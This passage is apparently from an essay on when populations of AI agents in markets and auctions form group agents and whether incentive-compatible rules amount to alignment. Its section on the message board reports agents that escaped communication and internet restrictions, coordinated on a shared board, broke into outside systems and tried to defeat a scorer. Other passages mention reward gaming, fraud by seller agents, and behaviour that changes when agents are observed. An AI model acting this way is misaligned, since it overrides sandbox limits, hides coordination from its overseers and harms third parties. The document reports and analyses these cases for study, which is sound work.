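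A population can also have dispositions that its members lack. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents earned a reward for picking the same name as a partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that the strength and form of such biases depend on group size, and that coordination can overturn individuals' initial biases. Such a shared preference is not yet a goal, because each agent is only trying to match its partner and none of them works to spread the name. But testing the agents one at a time would miss it, so individual tests can't establish that a population has no dispositions of its own.

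### The designer as part of the agent

The auction's provider has goals, holds beliefs about its customers, and changes the rules when results fall short. Perhaps the provider and its rules together form an agent that uses the bidders much as a retailer uses suppliers.

The actor-critic design, which is standard in reinforcement learning, gives this objection a formal basis. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and aims only at accuracy. The actor aims only at a high rating from the critic. Neither pursues the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that together they are equivalent to a single agent that maximises it. The arrangement is much the same when a designer adjusts prices to match the measured value of the results and bidders respond only to those prices.

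The objection is partly right. A steered population can carry out its designer's plans, so its joint results are no more benign than those plans. Premise 3 can still be defended as the claim that the rules create no *additional* agent. When the designer is a company with people in charge, the company was already an agent before the auction existed, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. List counts designing an institution as one of the roles that can make people answerable for what a group agent does. The claim becomes doubtful when an AI system monitors the results and adjusts the prices towards a target by itself. That arrangement has something like beliefs and goals, and it corrects itself, although no participant or human designer need share its view of what to do next.

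### A fixed auction, a treasury and a cartel

Agents bidding in a fixed computing auction are an aggregate, whether there are three of them or a thousand. Adding bidders changes the prices but doesn't give the group beliefs or goals of its own. The auction's formula can only reorder requests, so if demand doubles, it cannot rent more machines or persuade users to wait until the evening.

An aggregate that isn't a group agent can still do harm. Baronchelli recalls the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large automated selling programme interacted with high-frequency traders, and American markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. No one intended the crash, and the market had no goal that it served. Such failures are easier to contain in one respect, because a trading halt stops a crash, whereas a group agent may look for a way round the halt.

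Suppose the auction's revenue goes into a treasury, where a program forecasts demand and invests the money to meet a target. The forecast works as a belief and the target as a goal, and the program changes its investments when it misses the target. A treasury that could only rent one more machine whenever the average wait passed two seconds would be little more than a thermostat. It becomes more like an agent as it becomes able to buy more kinds of things.

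The treasury's goal may also differ from the designer's. In the three-bidder queue, A and B together pay 6 cents because they delay others. With enough machines to serve everyone at once, total value would rise from 15 cents to 21, but revenue would fall to zero because no bidder would delay another. A treasury with a target for the size of its fund would therefore have a reason to keep machines scarce, even if every bid were truthful. Incentive compatibility gives bidders a reason to bid truthfully but doesn't limit what the treasury does with their money.

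The fund is a group agent if its participants supply its beliefs and goals, meaning that their own reports or votes determine what it believes and buys. If one program makes the decisions instead, that program is the agent, and the bidders are its customers rather than members of a group agent.

A cartel among the bidders may or may not be a group agent. Baronchelli describes simulated markets in which simple learning algorithms, and in other cases language-model agents, came to charge high prices without communicating. He writes that what holds the prices up "is a regularity, and no one has signed it". Such a cartel resembles a strike, or something looser, and remains an aggregate. A cartel is much closer to a company if it has a coordinator that records bids, shares out the gains, punishes members who cheat and decides how to deal with a newcomer.

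The two cartels would respond differently if the provider changed the payment rule. In the loose cartel, each member would have to learn again by trial and error, and the high profits might disappear. The organised cartel could work out a new scheme and tell its members what to bid.

### The agents on the message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to have no contact with one another or the internet. They bypassed both restrictions, set up a shared message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible were copies of an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

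OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research study the records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

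Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that appeared unsolvable. They soon found a shortcut to the answers, but believed the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent most of their joint effort trying to defeat it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The mistake is good evidence of a shared belief. Agents posted it on the board and others took it up. It also explains what hundreds of them did over several days, which the way the scorer really worked does not. There is evidence of a shared goal too. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that gathered information for the rest. OpenAI describes others that stopped reasoning about their assignment and pursued whatever might help the collective. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions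 for Autonomous AI*, also concludes that coordination produced shared objectives beyond the assigned tasks. But the agents that made sacrifices often gave up little. METR found that recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had already lost its own chance of a good score.

The evidence on consistency is more mixed. One agent, which had succeeded the board's founder, sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing others and vetoing a plan. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Agents also criticised one another's plans. When one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as going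 too far.

But agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI writes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Activity fell sharply after 12 July. By then many runs had ended, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that METR had identified.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents had "built an organization", which is a fair description. A coordinator assigned work to others, the agents divided labour, and some worked on projects of no use to their own task. A sceptic could compare them to strikers, since most of them faced the same obstacle and each stood to gain from a general way past it, but that comparison does not explain these features. By List and Pettit's conditions,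 the active core was a group agent for a few days, though a loose one that depended heavily on a handful of members.

No incentive-compatible institution governed these agents. OpenAI had set no rules for how they should interact, because it didn't expect them to, and the scoring gave them a reason to appear successful. The episode therefore isn't evidence that auctions or payments turn populations into group agents. The agents were also mostly copies of one model, had one owner, and were working on nearly the same problem, so they had much more in common than the agents of rival firms would.

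It does show that a designer cannot assume that agents will stay separate. OpenAI believes the habit of unauthorised communication spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Agents had built an earlier board during training. OpenAI's repairs wiped it in early July, but agents in new runs had another by 8 July. A market designer who relies on premise 3 has to keep the participants from organising as well as choose the right payments.

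### Features that move a design towards agency

Shared memory matters more to whether a population is a group agent than the number of participants or the honesty of their reports, neither of which settles the question. It matters especially when it outlasts individual participants and they consult it when deciding what to do together. Prices that summarise past bids are a weak form of shared memory, while a board where agents record findings, plans and assignments is a strong one.

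A population is also closer to being a group agent when its institutions have resources and discretion over how to use them. An auction that hands its revenue to the provider each day has nothing to act with, but if it keeps the money and can spend it in many ways, it can pursue a target as circumstances change. If it can also alter its own rules, it is closer still, because it can respond to failure by changing how it works. Roles that give some participants authority over others, and that pass to a successor when the holder drops out, let the group keep to a plan.

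Some of these features also make an institution reliable. Törnberg's principles for governing AI agents include organised criticism, correction of errors and the ability to adapt, all of which the fixed auction lacks. A designer who builds them into the population removes much of the reason given for calling it a mere aggregate. Alternatively, people outside the population can review the results and change the rules themselves. This is slower and leaves errors in place between reviews, but the goals that guide each change then belong to those people rather than to a new group agent.

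## Incentive-compatible rules that build a collective agent

Incentive-compatible rules can help build a group agent, even though each agent in a market with such rules looks after itself. A group that is trying to act as one also benefits from honest members, and some researchers have deliberately used second-price auctions to build a single decision-maker. A designer who gets the payments right therefore does not automatically satisfy premise 3.

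### Why a group agent needs honest members

According to List and Pettit, a well-designed group agent needs incentive compatibility. Suppose three AI agents run a software project and must decide whether to release an update. They agree to release it only if it fixes the fault (p) and is secure (q), so the decision depends on whether "p and q" is true.

| | p: fixes the fault | q: is secure | p and q: release |
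|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the update meets both conditions and should not go out. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. To be consistent, the group must overrule a majority somewhere. Under *premise-based* voting, it votes only on p and q and derives the conclusion, so it releases the update although two of its three members oppose this. With three conditions instead of two, the group can accept a conclusion that every member rejects, because each agent may think a different condition fails. List and Pettit take this as evidence that such a group has attitudes of its own. The same individual opinions can lead to different group decisions under different procedures, so the opinions alone don't explain what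 the group does.

Under premise-based voting, agent 2 can block the release by lying and voting no on p, which then fails by two votes to one. Agent 3 can do the same by lying about q. If both lie, the group rejects both p and q, although a majority believes each of them.

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that lies like these undermine the idea of a group agent. If agents 2 and 3 care only about the release, they can block it whether the group votes on the premises or directly on the conclusion. If they care only about the premises, the group approves the release under both procedures, because in a direct vote they would vote yes against their own judgment. The result therefore depends on what the members want, not on the procedure, so Moen concludes that we explain more by looking at the members.

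The argument assumes that members know how the others will vote, which is more plausible for copies of one model than for agents from rival firms. The group's final position is also consistent even if some members lied, so an outsider may still find it useful to treat the group as an agent. But if strategic voting weakens group agency even partly, a designer who gives members a reason to be honest strengthens it, which is the opposite of what a defender of premise 3 would hope.

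### Bidding for the right to act

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a single decision-maker out of self-interested bidders. Their starting point is the standard problem of reinforcement learning, in which a system moves through a series of states and chooses an action in each, aiming for the greatest total reward. Normally one learner makes all the choices. Here there are many small agents, each able to make one kind of change to the current state, and at every step they bid in a second-price auction for the right to make it. The winner makes its change, collects any reward, and sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. Its net gain is

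reward now + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For example, a group might have to turn raw data into a report. Cleaners turn raw data into clean data, and analysts turn clean data into a report that earns 10. Sketchers skip the cleaning and turn raw data into a rough draft, which finishers turn into a report that earns 6. There are two agents of each kind, and γ is 0.9. An analyst will bid 10 for clean data, since the report earns 10. A cleaner can therefore expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 for clean data and bids 9 for the raw data, without needing to know anything about analysts except what they pay. Finishers bid 6 for a draft, so sketchers bid only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the raw data. A cleaner wins the raw data, then an analyst wins the clean data, so the group takes the better route.

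Each agent's correct bid is the total reward the group would collect if that agent acted now and the group made the best choices afterwards. Chang and colleagues prove that all agents bidding this way is an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than the strategy-proofness of an ordinary second-price auction, because a state's value to an agent now depends on how others will bid later.

There must be two agents of each kind. If a single finisher is the only agent that wants drafts, it can bid 100 and pay nothing, since the second-highest bid is zero. Sketchers then expect 90 for a draft and outbid the cleaners, so the group produces the report worth 6. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble, which arises because the seller receives more than the buyer pays. The designer could pay the seller only the second-highest bid, but then cleaners would earn nothing from selling clean data to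 a lone analyst. When two analysts bid the same amount, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, so the cleaner receives the right amount.

In experiments, the best version combined duplicate agents with paying the seller exactly what the buyer paid. In one test, the only reward was at the end of a chain of states. Groups without duplicates failed to find the best policy, while groups with them learned bids that passed the value of the reward back along the chain. Another group learned to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could read them, and succeeded about 93 per cent of the time. In a navigation task, a group adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills when the experimenters changed the rewarded goal. These are small problems, and training pushed every bidder to maximise its payments, so premise 2 held by construction.

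"The society of agents is itself an agent," Chang and colleagues write. They count anything that turns inputs into outputs as an agent, but their groups also come close to meeting List and Pettit's stricter conditions. The bids represent how promising each state is, the reward supplies a goal, and training corrects the bids when a route earns less than expected. No member has to hold the whole plan. The correction ends when training does, leaving something closer to a fixed policy. Even so, the group chooses well because its members bid truthfully, so in this design the rules that make each agent honest also make the group act as one.

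### Economies that breed their own members

The forerunner of this design is Hayek, a program named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, which Baum introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, which begins with agents made of random code. Each agent estimates the value of the state its actions would produce and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. An agent that grows rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself and takes a share of the copy's profits. Hayek deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

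One test was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks, with a reward only for a complete copy. Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight blocks.

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this to principles they took from Miller and Drexler: every resource has an owner, trades are voluntary, and money passes between agents without being created or destroyed. They also tested versions that broke these principles. When agents had any way to create money, they learned to exploit it and stopped solving the problem. When the highest bidder was likeliest to win but not certain to, Hayek never solved a problem with more than six blocks. So an economy like this can pursue a goal effectively, but the goal is whatever earns the agents money, even if the designer made it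 profitable by mistake.

Hayek isn't strictly incentive-compatible, because winners pay their own bids and so gain by bidding less than their true value. Competition and bankruptcy, rather than the payment rule, push bids towards true values. Chang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved that such bidding schemes lead to the best joint policy.

A recent version, *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Qu and colleagues, 2026), departs even further from truthful reporting. It replaces the evolved code with language-model agents, each with one prompt that determines when it may bid and another that determines what it does. The first time a new agent could act, the system sets its bid just above its strongest rival's and never changes it. Because the bid doesn't report the agent's valuation, the agent has nothing to lie about. Bad agents go bankrupt, and a model writes new ones by altering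 the prompts of rich agents or repairing those of poor ones.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents built on a small Llama model, each limited to about 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, improved from 15.9 per cent correct to a peak of 57.0 per cent. The same model's official score without those limits is 51.9 per cent. On financial research tasks, agents with one tool each improved from 45 to 60 per cent, while similar agents that debated the answer reached 50 per cent. Removing the auctions made the financial results worse. Qi and colleagues therefore got agents to work together towards one goal through a market that did not guarantee honesty.

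### Committees and coalitions

John Wentworth and Richard Ngo, who write about AI alignment, start with a single agent and ask whether it might be made of parts that trade or bargain.

Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes a two-member committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but it would swap either for a pizza with both toppings. No ordinary utility function describes these preferences. If the committee valued the pepperoni and mushroom pizzas equally, it would be willing to swap them, and if it valued one more, it would always accept a swap for that one. Yet nobody can exploit the committee through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee of utility maximisers can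 represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options.

His main example is a market. Suppose two traders have $100 between them, and the first buys only storage while the second buys only processors. At the same prices, the pair buys mostly storage if the first trader has $80 and mostly processors if the second does. The market's purchases depend on who became rich earlier, so no single utility function over goods describes them. The market also can't rank one division of wealth above another, because any trader who would lose from a change refuses it.

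This is only weak evidence that markets are agents. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent a consistent agent, but it doesn't follow that every committee or market is a group agent, because a committee that merely refuses changes is consistent without pursuing anything.

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as parts that look after their own interests and bargain with one another. He thinks companies and countries can work similarly, and gives the United States as an example of a coalition of states. He has also argued that such coalitions should use incentive-compatible procedures. If members instead agreed to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, each would have a reason to misreport its own, and any member that lost out would have a reason to break the agreement. Ngo's simplest alternative is for one member to cut a cake and the other to choose a slice.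 Even this isn't strategy-proof, because a cutter who knows that the chooser cares only for chocolate can offer one slice with slightly more than half the chocolate and keep everything else.

Ngo also imagines a fuller coalition with a prediction market, auctions for the right to carry out plans, and votes on values. The market's prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs, and the results of the votes as its goals. He calls these ideas speculative, and they aren't yet a formal model. He also concedes that a decision procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own and only turns the members' views into a decision. A defender of premise 3 would say the same about the auction for computing time. In Ngo's proposal, incentive compatibility keeps the coalition together, and the prices and votes make it an agent.

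### A theorem in favour of premise 3

*Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a contrary result about rules that turn the yes-or-no judgments of two or more agents into group judgments. The propositions being judged, together with their negations, form the *agenda*. The theorem uses five conditions.

1. **Path-connected agenda.** One proposition *conditionally entails* another if accepting the first and rejecting the second becomes contradictory once we add some other propositions from the agenda. The added propositions must be consistent with accepting the first, and also with rejecting the second. On a path-connected agenda, a chain of such steps leads from every proposition to every other, leaving aside any that logic alone makes true or false.
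2. **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every combination of individual judgments, as long as each agent's own judgments are complete and consistent.
3. **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are always complete and consistent.
4. **Responsiveness.** For every proposition that logic doesn't settle, the group accepts it for some combination of individual judgments and doesn't accept it for some other.
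5. **Non-manipulability.** An agent that disagrees with the group about a proposition can never bring the group round to its own view of that proposition by submitting different judgments.

On a path-connected agenda, the only rules that satisfy the other four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular agent's judgments. Gibbard's theorem is the corresponding result for voting.

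The reason is another result from the same paper. A rule with a universal domain is non-manipulable exactly when the group's view of each proposition depends only on the agents' views of that proposition, and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. But the propositions are logically connected, so majority voting on each one separately can produce contradictions. Premise-based voting avoids contradictions by making the release depend on the votes about p and q, and agent 2 exploits that dependence.

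The theorem covers the software project if release is a separate proposition and the agents may also disagree about the rule that links it to p and q. The first condition fails if the third question is just "p and q", because no chain of steps then leads from a rejection to an acceptance. The group can then avoid the theorem's result by accepting a proposition when all its members do and rejecting it otherwise. Under this rule, the group accepts "p and q" exactly when it accepts both parts, and no agent can gain by lying, but any single agent can block any proposition.

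A manipulable rule gives agents an opportunity to lie, and whether an agent takes it depends on what the agent wants. Dietrich and List prove that the theorem also holds for strategy-proofness if agents may have any preferences that favour group judgments closer to their own. If the agents care only about the premises, premise-based voting is strategy-proof. A designer who writes the agents' instructions could tell them to care only about p and q and let the release follow from those. In an open marketplace, the designer doesn't write the instructions, and a participant may not even want the group to share its beliefs. A seller's agent might know that a dataset is flawed and prefer that the group think otherwise. With preferences like these, even a dictatorship, in which the group adopts one agent's judgments, may give that agent a reason to lie.

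A group can also avoid inconsistency by giving up some of its judgments. It could vote only on the release and take no position on p or q, or it could require a large majority before accepting any proposition or its negation. With 100 agents and the full release agenda, including the linking rule, the threshold that guarantees consistency is 76 votes, and the group takes no position on a proposition when neither side reaches that threshold. Ordinary majority voting is consistent if the agents can be ordered from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, but a designer can't count on that.

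The theorem gives premise 3 some support. No strategy-proof rule that responds to more than one member can give a population a complete and consistent set of beliefs on closely connected questions. If one member dictates the outcome, the population's beliefs are just that member's own.

### Where the theorem doesn't reach

The support is narrow because most institutions proposed for AI agents aren't of this kind. Dietrich and List's model has no payments. With VCG payments, the three agents could decide on the release as they would on an upgrade to a shared tool, and none would gain by exaggerating its objection. The group would reach a decision without holding any view on whether the update is secure.

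The computing auction produces an order of service, and Chang and colleagues' economy produces one action at a time. Neither has to combine yes-or-no judgments into a consistent set, so neither conflicts with the theorem. The economy also relies on honesty being an equilibrium, a weaker condition than strategy-proofness. Groups can also form beliefs without a rule for combining reports, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did by reading one another's posts. Dietrich and List leave such deliberation for later work.

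### What the agents buy, and who pays

Populations of all four kinds exist, with and without a guarantee of honesty, and with and without coordination towards a common goal.

| | Works towards one goal | Remains an aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting is an equilibrium | Chang and colleagues' duplicated bidders | Second-price auction for places in a queue |
| No guarantee of honesty | Hayek, and Qi and colleagues' language-model agents | Auction of unrelated items in which winners pay their own bids |

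The fact that a population's rules are incentive-compatible therefore doesn't show whether it is a group agent. The two examples in the top row both use truthful bidding, but the bidders are buying different things. A place in a queue benefits only the bidder's owner, and the transaction ends there. In Chang and colleagues' economy, the winner buys control of a situation that the next winner inherits. Earlier agents learn from the price which situations are worth creating, so a series of separate choices works as a plan.

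The source of the money also matters. All the money in that economy ultimately comes from one reward, so every price measures progress towards the same thing. The many customers in an open market want different things, so its prices don't add up to a single objective. Both situations can occur in the patchwork of agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Four agents that produce a financial report for one client and pay one another for the parts resemble Chang and colleagues' group while the job lasts. Across thousands of jobs for unrelated clients, the same agents may be just traders. The patchwork would move towards a single agent if one customer came to account for most of the spending, even if no agent changed its behaviour and every bid stayed honest.

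Besides choosing truthful rules, a designer who wants an aggregate can therefore keep the customers numerous and independent, sell services that don't give the buyer control of a shared project, and settle accounts after each job so that no common fund builds up. But a patchwork would pass half-finished work from one specialist to the next to complete tasks that no member can do alone, so a designer who prevents these handoffs also gives up much of what the population could achieve.

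## Whether the results amount to alignment

At best, a steered population achieves what its designer wanted. Premise 4 is that this counts as alignment, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* that it can. Their example is the cake-cutting rule that Ngo suggests for coalitions. A person wants two greedy agents to have equal amounts, and the agent that cuts makes the pieces equal out of self-interest. Zhang and colleagues call this alignment, although neither agent cares about equality. They suggest searching automatically for suitable rules whenever people want something new, without changing the goals the agents acquired in training.

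The example works because the person's aim is fair, no one else needs the cake, and the rule covers everything the agents can do. Real markets rarely meet these conditions, and alignment in the broad sense also concerns the wishes of users and anyone else the agents affect.

### Where the rules run out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward with a worker's contract. Both cover only moving boxes across a room, and neither mentions vases because the room had none at the time. When a vase is later in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward counts only boxes, but the worker walks round it. Courts and custom add implied terms to the worker's contract, and the worker may also fear a bad reputation or feel guilty about the damage.

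A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why hardly anyone can write one. People can't foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee may cost more than it saves. Some actions can't be included in a contract because no court could verify them. A designer may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more later. The same reasons apply to rewards for AI systems, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat misspecified rewards as normal and largely unavoidable.

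Stronger payments can make the gaps worse. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable part of a job. The same problem arises in agent markets, where an agent charged a fee for near-duplicate database entries can lower the fee by rewording a duplicate until it looks new.

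An agent that shares the designer's aim has a reason to avoid the vase even when no rule mentions it, unlike an agent that behaves well only because the rules reward it. The two may act identically wherever the rules apply, and mechanism design is not meant to distinguish between them.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market in which customers rely on experts, as they do in medicine or law. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the sellers could tell which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 dollars and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 dollars and solved both kinds. Without rules, sellers with no stated objective and sellers told to maximise their own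 profit always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

A liability rule then forced sellers to solve the customer's problem. They did, but they still overcharged, which the rule allowed. These self-interested sellers behaved well only where the rule required it. When Erlei and Meub instead told sellers to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer, fraud almost disappeared without any rule. The liability rule removed a dishonest option rather than penalising it, so we can infer little about fines from this result.

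But sellers who took customers into account by maximising the combined payoff charged so little that the four in each market together lost an average of 60 dollars over 16 rounds. They had this aim only because the experimenters put it in their instructions, and in an open market the seller's owner writes the instructions. Reputation incentives had mixed effects. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised a market's total income from 234 to 322 dollars when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered income from about 15 dollars a round to 9.75 when they pursued their own profit.

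Experiments can partly test whether an agent is generous for its own sake. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, had models divide work and credits between themselves and another model, and in some runs told them that future partners would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous when their choices were public, so some of their generosity was a means of earning favours. Claude Fable 5.1 already valued the other model's credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public changed little. However, it was more willing to let the other model be shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games.

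These dispositions were not stable. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that an evaluation would average their credits over many runs, Fable began to favour copies of itself, and Sol became much less willing to give anything up. A shared aim that shifts with the description of the task is a poor safeguard in unforeseen situations. To fill the gaps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want agents that can consult the norms around them, as the worker does on seeing the vase, rather than agents with a fixed list of values built in. An agent still needs a reason to follow those norms, whether its own values or the expectation of a penalty.

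### Bad aims and absent parties

Incentive-compatible rules can serve bad aims as well as good ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite's monopoly broker gets honest reports from a buyer and a seller, then uses them in a way that halves the possible gains from trade. A government could pay agents to inform on its critics and use peer prediction to keep the reports truthful. If either result counted as alignment, the word would mean only obedience to whoever wrote the rules.

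A worthwhile aim can also lack legitimacy. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it. If it shuts them out of decisions that shape their lives, they resist it, evade it or leave. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls for penalties that are legitimate, proportional and reversible. Making an auction truthful does not by itself meet any of these demands, because bidding for a place in a queue does not give participants a say over what the queue is for.

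Other people are harmed without taking part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that orders supplies. Its order affects a rival's revenue and, if the supplies are safety-critical, the risk to workers, although none of these people authorised the agent. A designer can enter a valuation on behalf of bystanders, as Green and Laffont's artificial player does, but only for harms the designer can foresee and estimate. Charging for harm afterwards requires tracing its causes. A bad order may result from a misleading web page, the search that found it, the model that relied on it and the permission that let the agent buy, so assigning liability depends on records of all four.

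### The higher bid and the greater need

Suppose two personal agents bid in a second-price auction for a clinic's last appointment of the day. One user is well off and would pay 10 dollars to have a routine check today instead of next week. The other has a worsening infection and can spare only 4 dollars. Both agents bid honestly, so the first user gets the appointment for 4 dollars. The incentives work as intended and the auction maximises total value as measured in money, but the appointment goes to the user who needs it less.

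As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, ideal competitive trade reaches an outcome in which no one can gain without someone else losing. In effect, it also gives more weight to people who owned more at the start.

The clinic could correct for this without rewarding dishonest bids. If it thinks a dollar matters three times as much to the poorer user, it can multiply that user's bid of 4 by three, and the resulting 12 beats the other user's 10. The poorer user then pays the lowest bid that would still have won, 10/3, or about 3.33 dollars. Bidding honestly is still best because that price doesn't depend on the user's own bid. But the clinic has to learn who is poor from something other than the bids, and its users now have a reason to look poor. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) finds that providing a good outside the market can be justified when the people whose welfare counts most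 are willing to pay least. In the clinic, this could mean having a nurse rank patients by urgency instead of taking bids.

### Equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority access. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction among people with equal means. A division of resources passes his "envy test" if no one would prefer another person's purchases and unspent currency to their own.

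Suppose each clinic user receives 100 tokens. The user with the infection bids 60 and the other bids 20, so the first wins and pays 20. The winner now has the appointment and 80 tokens, and the loser has 100 tokens. The loser values the appointment at 20 tokens, so the winner's position is worth 100 tokens to the loser, who therefore does not envy the winner. The auction in dollars failed the no-envy test because the poorer user would have swapped places with the richer one.

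However, equal budgets work only if tokens can't be exchanged for money. Tomašev and colleagues consider letting people exchange agent currencies for ordinary ones under regulation. If this is allowed, a user who is behind on rent may sell the tokens, and the appointment will again go to whoever has more dollars. If it isn't, unspent tokens are useful only in later auctions. The proof that truthful bidding is best assumed that a bidder values the money it keeps, but an agent with tokens has to guess what they will buy next month, as the autobidder for computing time does with its monthly budget.

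Giving users equal budgets also doesn't meet their needs equally. The user with the infection may need transport and medicine as well as an appointment, and has to buy all three with the same 100 tokens that a healthy user spends on convenience. Dworkin dealt with illness separately, through an imaginary insurance market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or use what they win more efficiently, that people without agents would need some other way to be heard, and that fairness can reduce the total value produced. Their scheme would make a market fairer to its participants, as long as the tokens keep their purpose, but would do much less for people outside it.

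### Markets with a mission

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", a term from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on directing markets towards public goals such as protecting the climate. Agents would earn currency for contributing to an agreed mission. People outside the market could then benefit, and profit would no longer determine the aim.

The proposal assumes that people have agreed on the mission through suitable democratic processes, but reaching that agreement is the hardest part of making the mission legitimate. Tomašev and colleagues report five criticisms of earlier mission policies: they oversimplify contested problems, rely too much on government direction, hear from too few of the people concerned, favour particular firms or industries, and have unintended effects. For example, an environmental mission might hold back growth in poorer countries. Tomašev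 and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead of chosen firms or industries. This again raises the problem of measuring outcomes, and they accept that agents may find ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

A mission also gives the market a single goal and a single source of money. Those features helped Chang and colleagues' bidders act as one decision-maker. Using a mission to satisfy premise 4 may therefore weaken premise 3. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss separate currencies for local communities, which would keep the goals and the funds apart.

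### The appeal of having no collective agent

Premise 3 also holds that a population is safer if it isn't a group agent. Such a population has no goal of its own to pursue against people. A member with a bad goal can't count on the others to help, at least until they collude. Failures may also stay small, because independent systems would tend to make different mistakes. If a single system serves a thousand people, one bias can harm all of them.

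That independence is easy to lose. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a clinic in which each patient had a separate agent. When the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and couldn't message one another, at least one stopped responding in 118 of 120 runs. The damage was limited. In the 60 runs where patients gave their information over several calls, at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients called back and got no answer. But none of those 63 had an appointment by their deadline, because no other agent took over their case in time.

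### Who answers, and who notices

Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't find a table, even though fully booked restaurants have empty ones. Every system has met its own objective, but none was responsible for monitoring their combined effect.

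*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a decision procedure as having a *responsibility gap* when something goes wrong and no agent is individually responsible. For example, if three agents unanimously approve a faulty software update, none could have stopped it by changing its own vote. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, in group decisions resembling the discursive dilemma, only a dictatorship can rule out such gaps without fragmenting responsibility among the members.

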